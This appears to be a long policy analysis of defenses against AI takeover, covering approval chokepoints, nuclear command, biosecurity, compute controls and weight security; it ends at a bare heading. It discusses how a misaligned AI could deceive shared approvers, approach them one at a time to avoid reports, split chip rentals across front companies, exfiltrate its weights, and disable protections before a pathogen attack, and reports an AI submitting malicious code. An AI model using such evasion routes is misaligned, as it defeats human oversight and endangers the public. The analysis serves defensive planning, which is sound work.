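AI systems tested the mathematical layer in November 2026. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about them seem very hard to solve, even for quantum computers. The main US standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster to work with. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical attacks had made essentially no use of that structure.

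On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that exploits it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Cryptographers had expected it to grow exponentially.

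The difference is huge for large *n*. Ignoring constants, raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 would increase an exponential running time from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹⁰²⁴, but the new kind of running time only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰.

Those figures illustrate the growth rate and aren't estimates of the real attack, whose hidden factors are enormous. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far out of reach. Stronger versions of the standards also add components while keeping *n* at 256. Ryan advised organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, and NIST (2026), the US agency that sets them, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in them.

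The mathematical layer held, but it now looks less permanent. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported that another Claude model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though this affected no production systems.

There are also discoveries the public can't assess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes a December 2 joint statement in which US security officials said AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some cryptography in use. The officials saw no immediate, widespread threat, but as of December 4 they hadn't said which systems were involved.

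CIRG also mentions that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Computer scientists had treated it as a probable limit on every computer.

So a defense based on a proof, like the one-time pad, deserves more trust than one based on a problem that nobody has yet solved. CIRG recommends two measures that suit the weaker kind: combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. Other results in the same release helped defenders by strengthening the case for lattices without the extra structure.

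A limit can also be real but make little practical difference. For example, an AI that can't break a cipher may still be able to steal the key. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern argues that people who expect hard computational problems to keep AI weak overlook that it could use extra resources and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns.

### Five approvers

Suppose the technical routes are closed and a dangerous step needs approval from five people. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each one (an invented figure) and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

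| Assumption | Chance that the AI gets all five approvals |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 20% chance with each person | 0.032% |
| 100 separate attempts | About 3% |
| Unlimited attempts, but one report ends the plan | About 0.035% |
| One attempt, with a 10% chance that a single deception fools everyone | About 10% |
| One attempt, 60% chance with each person | About 8% |
| One attempt, 90% chance with each person | About 59% |

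The AI is unlikely to get 100 attempts. If it approaches all five people and those who refuse report it half the time, each person has a 40% chance of reporting it, and the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If a single report ends the plan, being able to try again adds almost nothing to the AI's chance of success.

An AI could approach people one at a time and stop at the first refusal, so that only one person could report it. This would lower the chance of detection to about 50% per attempt. A rule requiring every request to go to all five approvers at once would prevent this.

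Independence matters more than the number of approvers. If there is a 10% chance that one deception fools all five approvers, a single attempt succeeds about 10% of the time, roughly 300 times as often as before. In those cases nobody refuses, so nobody reports the attempt. Halving the chance of a shared deception would halve the risk, while adding five more approvers would leave it at 10%.

Such a deception might look like good advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people would have good reasons to trust the AI, rather than being won over by something like a sales pitch. Whether the deception worked would depend on whether they noticed that something was off and looked into it. Five officials who read the same AI-written briefing could then all be misled at once, as could judges who share one AI model for legal research.

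Approvers should get their facts from different sources and confirm requests with one another in person or over a separate channel. The $25 million video-call fraud worked because the victim believed the people on the screen were real colleagues.

If all five people must approve and each is independently unreachable 10% of the time, approval is possible only 59% of the time. Secret sharing, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend, is a compromise that splits a key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can rebuild it. One version hides the key in a curve that takes three points to determine and gives each person one point. Any two points fit a curve for every possible key, so two people learn nothing about the key from their points, however much computing power they have.

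If a decision needs approval from any three of five people rather than all five, enough of them are available 99% of the time, but the AI's chance of winning over enough of them rises from 0.032% to nearly 6%. Waiting for all five might be justified for a missile launch, but probably not for a hospital's emergency system.

Joint approval also makes doing nothing the default, which is right for a launch but wrong for shutting down a dangerous AI. If five people all had to approve a shutdown, the AI could block it by winning over any one of them, which it would manage 67% of the time.

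### Nuclear weapons and military decisions

Nuclear forces have the best-known chokepoints. In the United States, two officers in a missile control center must turn their launch keys together. However, the president can order a strike alone. The officers' job is to check that the order is authentic, not whether the reason for it is true. An AI would therefore gain more by deceiving the president than by bribing missile crews.

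A false warning of attack could fool everyone in the chain of command at once. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported a handful of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The case shows the value of having a skeptical person in the chain, but a deliberate deception could be more convincing than that false alarm because an AI could fake hundreds of missiles.

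The political commitments are limited. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and the agreement didn't cover conventional weapons or the warning systems that would inform a nuclear decision.

After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

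Without a text, nobody can say what "involved" requires. It might mean that a person approves every strike, sets the rules in advance or reads a report afterward, and only the first is a decision chokepoint. A 2023 Pentagon directive similarly calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each target.

### Too much to guard

Critics of the RAND proposal point out that people have already beaten many of the safeguards it relies on. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, wrecked around 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers weren't connected to the internet. It probably got in on USB drives. Someone can walk through the door of a shielded room or give away a password, and a superintelligence should be better than human spies at getting people to do such things.

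Vermeer and Heitzenrater could reply that they expect single layers to fail, and that Stuxnet took years of work and was eventually discovered. But it was discovered after the damage was done, and detection helps a defender only if it comes before the irreversible step.

More than twenty years ago, Yudkowsky ran "AI box" experiments in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He often won, though some gatekeepers held out. There were only a few games, each with a single gatekeeper, and the players kept the transcripts private. Still, the results count against assuming that 20% is a safe estimate of how often one person gives in. Even at 60%, five independent approvers would stop the AI about 92% of the time, as the table shows.

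In July 2026, a software maintainer whose approval was needed stopped a real AI, Mythos 5, by refusing its malicious code. The model wasn't superintelligent, and one refusal is little evidence.

The more serious objection is the number of things that need guarding. Besides nuclear weapons, a society has chemical plants, water systems, power stations and cars that hackers could turn into weapons. An AI that wanted to frighten people into surrender might need only a few of them. If 1,000 dangerous sites each had five independent approvers and an AI tried every site at once, it would have about a 27% chance of getting through at one or more. Thousands of people would probably report the attempt, but perhaps too late to protect a site where it had succeeded.

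In practice, many sites would have weaker rules, and the AI could look for the site with the weakest. Putting good rules in place everywhere could take years. That is a reason to start with the systems that could kill the most people, and to make some of them impossible to operate remotely.

Approval rules don't cover weapons that nobody has thought of, and if an AI invented one from new science and built it with its own equipment, there would be no human step to block. The proposal therefore does little against the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's cavalry comparison. It does more against an AI that has to use existing weapons and infrastructure. It would also stop terrorists or would-be dictators who used an obedient AI to attack the same systems.

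### When approval blocks an engineering route

An approval rule blocks an engineering route when the equipment can't work without the approval and the AI can't get the same result elsewhere. If either condition fails, the rule restrains only those who choose to obey it.

| Step | Approval blocks it when | Approval blocks nothing when |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a missile | The weapon stays locked without codes that people hold offline | Launch software can supply the codes itself |
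| Running a dangerous experiment | Staff have to unlock the machine or materials | The AI controls another laboratory with the same equipment |
| Changing critical software | The system accepts only code that several people have signed | The AI can exploit a flaw in the version already running |
| Operating a fleet of robots | The hardware stops unless people regularly renew its permission | The AI builds robots without that check |

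The last row draws on Gruetzemacher's proposal that autonomous robots should need periodic cryptographic permission from infrastructure that humans control, with no way for software to override the requirement. Permission that expires is safer than permission that lasts until someone withdraws it, because the AI has to keep persuading people to renew it. Gruetzemacher would also require two people to be physically present to restart a power station after an emergency shutdown.

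### When automation removes the approver

Even a well-placed chokepoint loses its value if the people in it stop making decisions. A reviewer who has to approve 600 AI actions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see one about every 17 working days and may be in the habit of approving everything by then. A manager who notices that the reviewer never refuses an action may eliminate the job to save money.

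Gruetzemacher calls the large-scale version of this "slow capture". It resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but staff also lose the skills to work without AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes working with Moon on a mathematical model of how handing decisions to AI could erode people's ability to shape the future.

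One remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals, letting software handle routine actions and saving human attention for the few that are dangerous and hard to reverse. A company could also slip in fake harmful requests to check whether reviewers catch them, as airports add images of weapons to luggage scans. This would give reviewers a reason to stay alert and show managers whether the approval step still worked.

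Armies have another reason to remove the human approver, because a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. A country that kept human approval while a rival dropped it would be under pressure to follow, especially in a crisis. A commitment that each side could check would reduce that pressure much more than a spoken assurance, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that a weapon's software waits for a person.

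## What does biosecurity buy?

Takeover scenarios that include a physical attack usually include an engineered disease. Sable starts a pandemic, Byrnes's superintelligence hires people to release new pathogens, and the AI in AI 2027 releases a dozen of them. An attacker wouldn't need an arms industry to make a pathogen, and it would kill people while leaving power stations and data centers intact. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that biology also favors the attacker because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to pay for protection everywhere.

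Biological attacks have been rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history. Yet American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Most people with the skills to carry out an attack don't want to, but a misaligned AI might, so the rarity of past attacks offers limited reassurance.

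There is better evidence that the laboratory work itself is hard. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks, some with help from a mid-2025 AI model and the rest with only the internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks. But on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists. Today's models are much stronger than either of those, but the contrast suggests that an AI would be short of skilled workers and materials rather than knowledge. So defenses at the physical steps can still work against an AI that knows all the biology.

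### Screening orders and customers

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies, so those companies' checks on sequences and customers are the first good chance to stop an attack. The industry developed its first screening software in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

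Most of this software compares an order with a list of known pathogens and toxins. It can miss altered sequences and close relatives of listed organisms. In 2017, Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, which is harmless to people, from DNA sold by a company that screened its orders. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend function-based screening, which predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles. Such predictions are still difficult, so companies would probably also need the lists for some time.

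AI design tools make the weakness of lists more serious. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used open-source AI software to redesign 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. They ran tens of thousands of the variants through the screening tools that DNA companies use, and the tools did not detect them reliably. The team then worked with the toolmakers on a patch, after which the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

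The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The patch shows that defenders can close a gap once they know about it, but an attacker who found the same gap would not have reported it. The remaining 3% also matters if an AI can keep trying, which is a good reason to back up the sequence check with a customer check.

### Screening law in the US, UK and EU

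The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

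- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) through screening software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years;
- ensure that any benchtop machine it sells refuses jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will test suppliers and their software with simulated attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

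*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions *Science* gathered from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only to new benchtop machines, while laboratories already own many older ones. The government has also given NIST a lot of work without enough money to do it.

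The funding limit is the most serious gap if an AI has a front company, because the company could spend private money at a supplier that has no federally funded customers and so doesn't need certification. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier, and bipartisan bills in both chambers could provide the basis for that. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

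Britain published screening guidance in 2024 but left compliance voluntary. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening compulsory across the EU. Lawmakers were still debating the act in July 2026 (The Munich Eye, *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the US.

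An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so average standards can be misleading. The funder Sentinel Bio has proposed that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, meeting both goals would mean that about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order.

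An AI that picked a supplier at random would then have a 28% chance of getting its order filled, and a wrong guess could bring in the police. If it knew which suppliers were careless, it would nearly always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and company disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Once it had the DNA, the AI would still need someone to do the laboratory work. Cloud laboratories run experiments that customers design remotely, which would suit an AI that can't do the work itself. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no uniform or mandatory checks on these customers or the experiments they request. In the US, standard laboratory safety rules don't apply to such companies unless they receive federal funding. Closing this gap might protect against a rogue AI as much as a better DNA law would.

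### Noticing an outbreak early

If someone releases a pathogen, the response can't begin until somebody notices the outbreak. Hospitals watch for unusual numbers of sick patients, but by the time those numbers rise, the disease is already widespread. Hospitals can also mistake a new disease for a familiar one. The first American COVID-19 patients arrived during flu season with flu-like symptoms.

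Sewage gives an earlier signal because infected people shed the virus whether or not they see a doctor. In studies, the COVID-19 virus appeared in wastewater four to seven days before clinical cases surged. If infections double every three days, an outbreak is 2.5 times smaller when detected four days earlier and five times smaller when detected seven days earlier.

Between 2021 and 2024, the US government spent about $500 million on a wastewater monitoring network that covers roughly 47% of the population. But the network mostly tests for known pathogens. BioWatch, an older American program that samples city air for signs of a biological attack, has the same limitation and takes 12 to 36 hours to return a result.

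Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Software would learn what a city's sewage normally contains and flag anything unfamiliar, especially if the amount grew each week. This could reveal a pathogen no one was looking for before it made anyone ill, like the quiet-spreading weapons in AI 2027. Metagenomic sequencing costs much more than standard testing, and the US has no system that uses it to monitor the whole country continuously.

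An early warning also has to lead to action. South Korea and the United States both detected their first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020. By mid-February, South Korea was running about 20,000 tests a day. Until the end of February, US rules prevented most laboratories from using tests they had developed themselves.

### Clean air, masks and vaccines

Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of an airborne disease even before anyone has identified it. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters trap the particles that carry germs, and ultraviolet lamps damage the germs' genetic material. Once a building has the equipment, the people inside don't have to change their behavior or believe there is a threat. Cleaner air protects people less in a face-to-face conversation than across a room, and it does little against diseases that spread through water, food or insects.

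Protective equipment helps the people who have to keep working. An N95 mask filters at least 95% of fine test particles, though a badly fitting one leaks. A government that stockpiled reusable respirators could protect the staff of hospitals, power stations, water plants and food suppliers, whose work could keep a pandemic from turning into a general collapse.

Vaccines and treatments usually come later because scientists have to match them to the disease. Regulators authorized the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, a record. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a "warm start" next time, in which scientists have already developed prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, hospitals have clinical trial contracts ready, and manufacturers have capacity in reserve.

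Even a much faster vaccine would come too late for an unchecked outbreak. If infections kept doubling every three days, a single case could grow to 8 billion in about 99 days. With a doubling time of 12 days, that would take more than a year. Clean air, masks and quarantine therefore make fast vaccines more valuable by giving scientists time to produce them.

### Could these measures stop measles?

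Buterin estimates the combined effect of such measures in *My response to AI 2027*. He supposes that better air cuts transmission 4-fold, that tests which immediately tell people they are infected cut it another 3-fold by letting them quarantine, and that stronger respiratory immunity cuts it another 1.5-fold. Each measure acts on the transmission that the others leave, so together they cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5).

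Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects up to about 18 other people where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut in transmission would bring that number down to 1, just enough to stop an outbreak from growing. Buterin's range for the reduction is roughly 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end each case would still infect up to 1.8 people. His individual figures are illustrative, not measured, though he thinks the technology could eventually do better.

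The calculation also assumes that the measures reach everyone. If each instead covered half of transmission, independently of the others, better air would cut that half by three quarters and leave 62.5% of the original transmission. By the same reasoning, detection would leave 66.7% and immunity 83.3%. Together they would leave about 35%, which is only a 2.9-fold cut, and each measles case would still infect more than six people.

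The table compares measles with a disease in which each case infects three people, roughly like the first strain of the COVID-19 virus. The shares of people infected come from a standard model in which everyone mixes at random, nobody starts out immune and nobody changes their behavior.

| Share of transmission that each measure covers | Total cut | Measles: people infected per case | Measles: share eventually infected | Early COVID-19: people infected per case | Early COVID-19: share eventually infected |
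|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 | Nearly everyone | 3 | 94% |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 6.3 | Nearly everyone | 1.04 | 8% |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.5 | 89% | 0.4 | Outbreak dies out |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.6 | 66% | 0.3 | Outbreak dies out |
| 100% | 18-fold | 1 | Outbreak stops growing | 0.2 | Outbreak dies out |

Partial protection would thus greatly reduce infections in a pandemic like COVID-19 but barely reduce them for a disease as contagious as measles. It would still slow the more contagious disease, which could give vaccine makers more time. But an attacker who could design a pathogen might make it contagious enough to overcome partial protection, so a country needs much wider coverage to resist a deliberate attack than to prepare for the average natural outbreak.

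Coverage may also be less evenly spread than the table assumes. If half of transmission gets all three measures and the other half gets none, total transmission falls only 1.9-fold, and each measles case still infects 9.5 people. This could easily happen if only rich cities bought the measures. The next dollar would then do more in a place with no protection than in one that already has two of the measures.

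Buterin doesn't think the defenses have to defeat an attack completely, because a high chance of the attack even partly failing might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues similarly think human attackers would be less tempted by biological weapons if countries could limit the damage and recover quickly.

### What could get past biosecurity

Mirror life would challenge several of these defenses. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and natural life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror microbe would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize molecules largely by their shape, so people, animals and plants might have little resistance to it, and ordinary vaccine methods might not work against it. Filters could still trap it, but a microbe that could live in soil and infect crops wouldn't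 have to spread through indoor air.

Nobody is known to have made a mirror microbe, and preventing people from making one looks far easier than defending against it. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a new US policy bars federal funding for mirror-life research, but Congress would have to pass a law to control privately funded work.

The same policy bans funding for six other kinds of risky research, and some scientists fear that its vague wording will discourage useful studies. Officials had already paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Overly broad rules could block research that defenders need for vaccines and treatments.

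An attacker could also release several diseases at once. If defenders had an independent 90% chance of containing each of twelve diseases, they would have only a 28% chance of containing them all. This would weaken vaccination most, because scientists might have to develop twelve vaccines at the same time. Air cleaning would be less affected, since the same filters and lamps act on every airborne disease.

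An AI with its own laboratory could avoid DNA suppliers. The US rule for benchtop DNA synthesizers might stop it from misusing a new machine, but not from using an older one or building its own. The defenses against spread would still work, although sequencing could give false reassurance if the AI controlled the software that analyzed the results.

Biosecurity doesn't help against non-biological attacks. Buterin acknowledges that his estimate covers neither mirror life nor the mosquito-sized killer drones in AI 2027, but he doubts that either would give an AI a sudden, clean victory, and he expects people to find ways to defend against both. But an AI could still switch methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its chance of success by the engineering route is 0.5 using disease and 0.3 using its next-best method. If biosecurity cut the chance using disease to 0.1, the AI would use the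 other method, and its chance of success would fall only to 0.3.

### Terrorists, rogue AIs and superintelligence

How much biosecurity helps depends heavily on what the attacker can do and what other options it has. Nobody has measured these effects, so the ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Defense | Against terrorists | Against a limited rogue AI | Against a superintelligence |
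|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | High | High until it gains a trusted customer's help or its own laboratory | Low |
| Detection by sequencing | High | High | Moderate if people control the system, otherwise low |
| Clean air and protective equipment | High for airborne disease | High for airborne disease | Moderate for airborne disease, none for other weapons |
| Fast vaccines and treatments | Moderate to high | Moderate | Low without help from a comparably capable AI |

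Terrorists have to buy materials, and the police can arrest them if a supplier reports a suspicious order. They also have few alternatives that could kill millions of people. A terrorist who fails to get a pathogen might turn to guns or explosives, but these can't start a pandemic. The possibility of switching to another method therefore weakens biosecurity much less against terrorists than against an AI.

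A limited rogue AI resembles a terrorist group that has excellent scientific advice but can't do physical work itself. It would have to find a laboratory and someone to work in it, and each order or new recruit could expose it. Screening orders is especially useful at this stage because an AI whose order is blocked may have no other supplier it can trust. If it attacks computers instead, biosecurity has still removed one of the few engineering routes that might need little industry and only a few helpers.

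A superintelligence might design around the screening tools, or gain control of a laboratory that doesn't need to place orders. Physical protection would keep some of its value, because a filter blocks particles however persuasive the attacker is. But a superintelligence would also have the widest choice of other weapons. If people had already put it in charge of hospitals and air systems, it could switch off the protection before attacking.

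Biosecurity is unusual among defenses against AI takeover because it would be worth having even if no AI ever attacked. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. A $10-billion-a-year program would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another loss that size by about 0.07 percentage points. Gronvall wants governments to spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness because both would be useful in the next pandemic, whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

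## What do compute controls, hardened infrastructure and shutdown plans buy?

An AI needs chips to run on, whether it plans to bribe ministers or design a pathogen. This is the main reason many people rank compute controls above other defenses. Chips are also easier to control than money or knowledge, because nobody can copy them and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose compute controls cut an AI's chance of success by a third on both routes. In the earlier free-choice model, the risk would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, a bigger drop than either societal or technical defenses achieved alone. But compute controls have this effect only on an AI that has to find its own chips. If half of all attempts came from AIs already running on their owners' machines, the average risk would fall only to 0.50.

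### Tracking the chips

US export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but smugglers get around them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally.

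On the day of the hearing, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, none of the three had become law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.
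- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

The Chip Security Act leaves the method of tracking open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to a device near the server.

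The chip industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

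The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March has some obvious gaps. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it requires only one of the listed methods, which the Commerce Department would choose. Inspections have to be "periodic" but not random, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

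Congress wrote these bills to keep chips out of China, and they would do less against a rogue AI. A location check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or what it is running. An AI that rents chips in an Ohio data center would pass this check. Tracking would help more against a front company quietly building its own data center, and it would show officials where the large clusters they might need to switch off are.

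### Checking who rents them

Cloud companies can verify a customer's identity before renting out chips, and then watch for unusual use. A person willing to act as a front for an AI can pass the identity check, as fronts can at a bank. The size of the order is another clue, because METR's researchers put the dangerous scale for rogue AIs at more than 10,000 H100 chips, and few ordinary customers rent that many.

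But if cloud companies looked closely only at customers renting more than 1,000 chips, an AI that wanted 10,000 could rent 500 through each of 20 front companies. If each front had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the AI would have about a 36% chance of getting all the chips unnoticed. Sharing records between cloud companies would help only if the records showed that the fronts were connected.

The remote-access rule in the AI Overwatch Act would give cloud companies a legal reason to find out who is behind an account, but they would be looking for Chinese AI companies. A rogue AI working through an American front with no links to China might attract no extra attention.

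### Keeping the weights in

To leave its developer's servers, an AI has to copy its weights elsewhere or get someone else to do it. The developer can't recall a copy once it is out, so preventing the first copy does more than catching later ones. Prevention works whether the AI tries to exploit a software flaw or persuade an engineer.

One simple protection is to limit how much data can leave the servers. If the weights filled a terabyte and the servers could send out only 5 gigabytes a day, an AI would need at least 200 days to copy them out. A developer could also encrypt the weights and require several employees to approve any transfer.

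The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts at a meeting on AI and cyber risk were very worried that AI companies' security was lagging behind the strategic value of their model weights. Most security planning also focuses on theft by someone other than the model itself. RAND has published security levels for protecting weights, but Gruetzemacher found no framework designed for a model that copies itself out. A model that writes and maintains its developer's software already has access to internal systems, and may have more information about their security than the staff do.

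The legal requirements for protecting model weights are light. California's 2025 frontier AI law makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but doesn't set a minimum standard. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments themselves work to strengthen this protection.

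### When compute controls lose their value

Compute controls get weaker as AI systems need fewer chips. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell about tenfold in two years. If the number of chips needed to run a dangerous system fell at the same rate, a system that needed 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. By then, a rule that applied only to customers renting more than 1,000 chips would not cover it. In Byrnes's scenario, where one chip can match one human mind, almost any office could house a dangerous AI.

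Controls on training AI models would probably last longer than controls on running them, because training a stronger successor takes far more chips than running one copy of an existing model. Even if compute controls no longer kept an escaped AI from surviving, they might still limit how much it could do. A system hiding on a few stolen gaming computers couldn't talk to a million people at once or test thousands of protein designs overnight.

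The controls do almost nothing if the AI is already running on its owner's authorized machines. In AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't need to smuggle chips, fool a cloud company or steal its own weights, because OpenBrain gives it one of the largest data centers in the world. The relevant limits would be OpenBrain's own rules on how much computing each project may use, who can see what is running, and who can stop it.

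Compute controls therefore work best against an AI that people have rejected and worst against one they trust. The same is true of financial identity checks, so a society that relied on both could still have little protection against an AI that had gained its developer's trust.

### Will software favor attackers or defenders?

Secure software protects the other technical defenses. Air filters and disease sensors are no use if an AI can switch them all off, and *My response to AI 2027* lists preventing this as one of the conditions for Buterin's biodefense plan. Buterin expects defenders to eventually have a large advantage in cybersecurity, though many security professionals think attackers will always find a way in.

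He accepts that an attacker who had the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws. But if such tools were widely available, software developers would run them before releasing anything, and attackers would be searching code already checked with the same tools. He also argues that the number of bugs per thousand lines has been falling in the most carefully written code. His evidence for this trend deserves little weight because it is a survey he had an AI model compile.

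The argument that developers can search first is stronger. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and one pass of an AI tool has a 90% chance of finding each. If the developer runs the tool once, about ten flaws remain, and an attacker with the same tool is almost certain to find at least one. After two passes, the attacker's chance falls to about 60%, and after three, to about 9%. The developer can run as many passes before release as its resources allow.

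That calculation assumes each pass has an independent chance of finding each flaw. If the tool always missed the same kind of flaw, ten passes would be no better than one at finding it. An attacker with a different tool might find what the developer's tool missed.

Formal verification avoids this problem for some kinds of flaw. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas testing checks only selected inputs. People have rarely used it because the proofs take so much work, but AI can now do much of that work. People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check the proof.

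A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Buterin expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are hard to write down, and others because companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither problem should apply to whether an attacker can take over a system that keeps people alive. He seems right about a valve controller with one job, but less so about a hospital network, where hundreds of people need different kinds of access and the rules change every week.

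A proof about software also depends on the chip working as documented. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that people can inspect it, and he mentions IRIS, an early project. He adds that much of this technology would help countries verify a treaty on advanced hardware. But an AI that had persuaded an employee to share a password could still get in, even if the hardware and software were perfect.

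### The cyber range results

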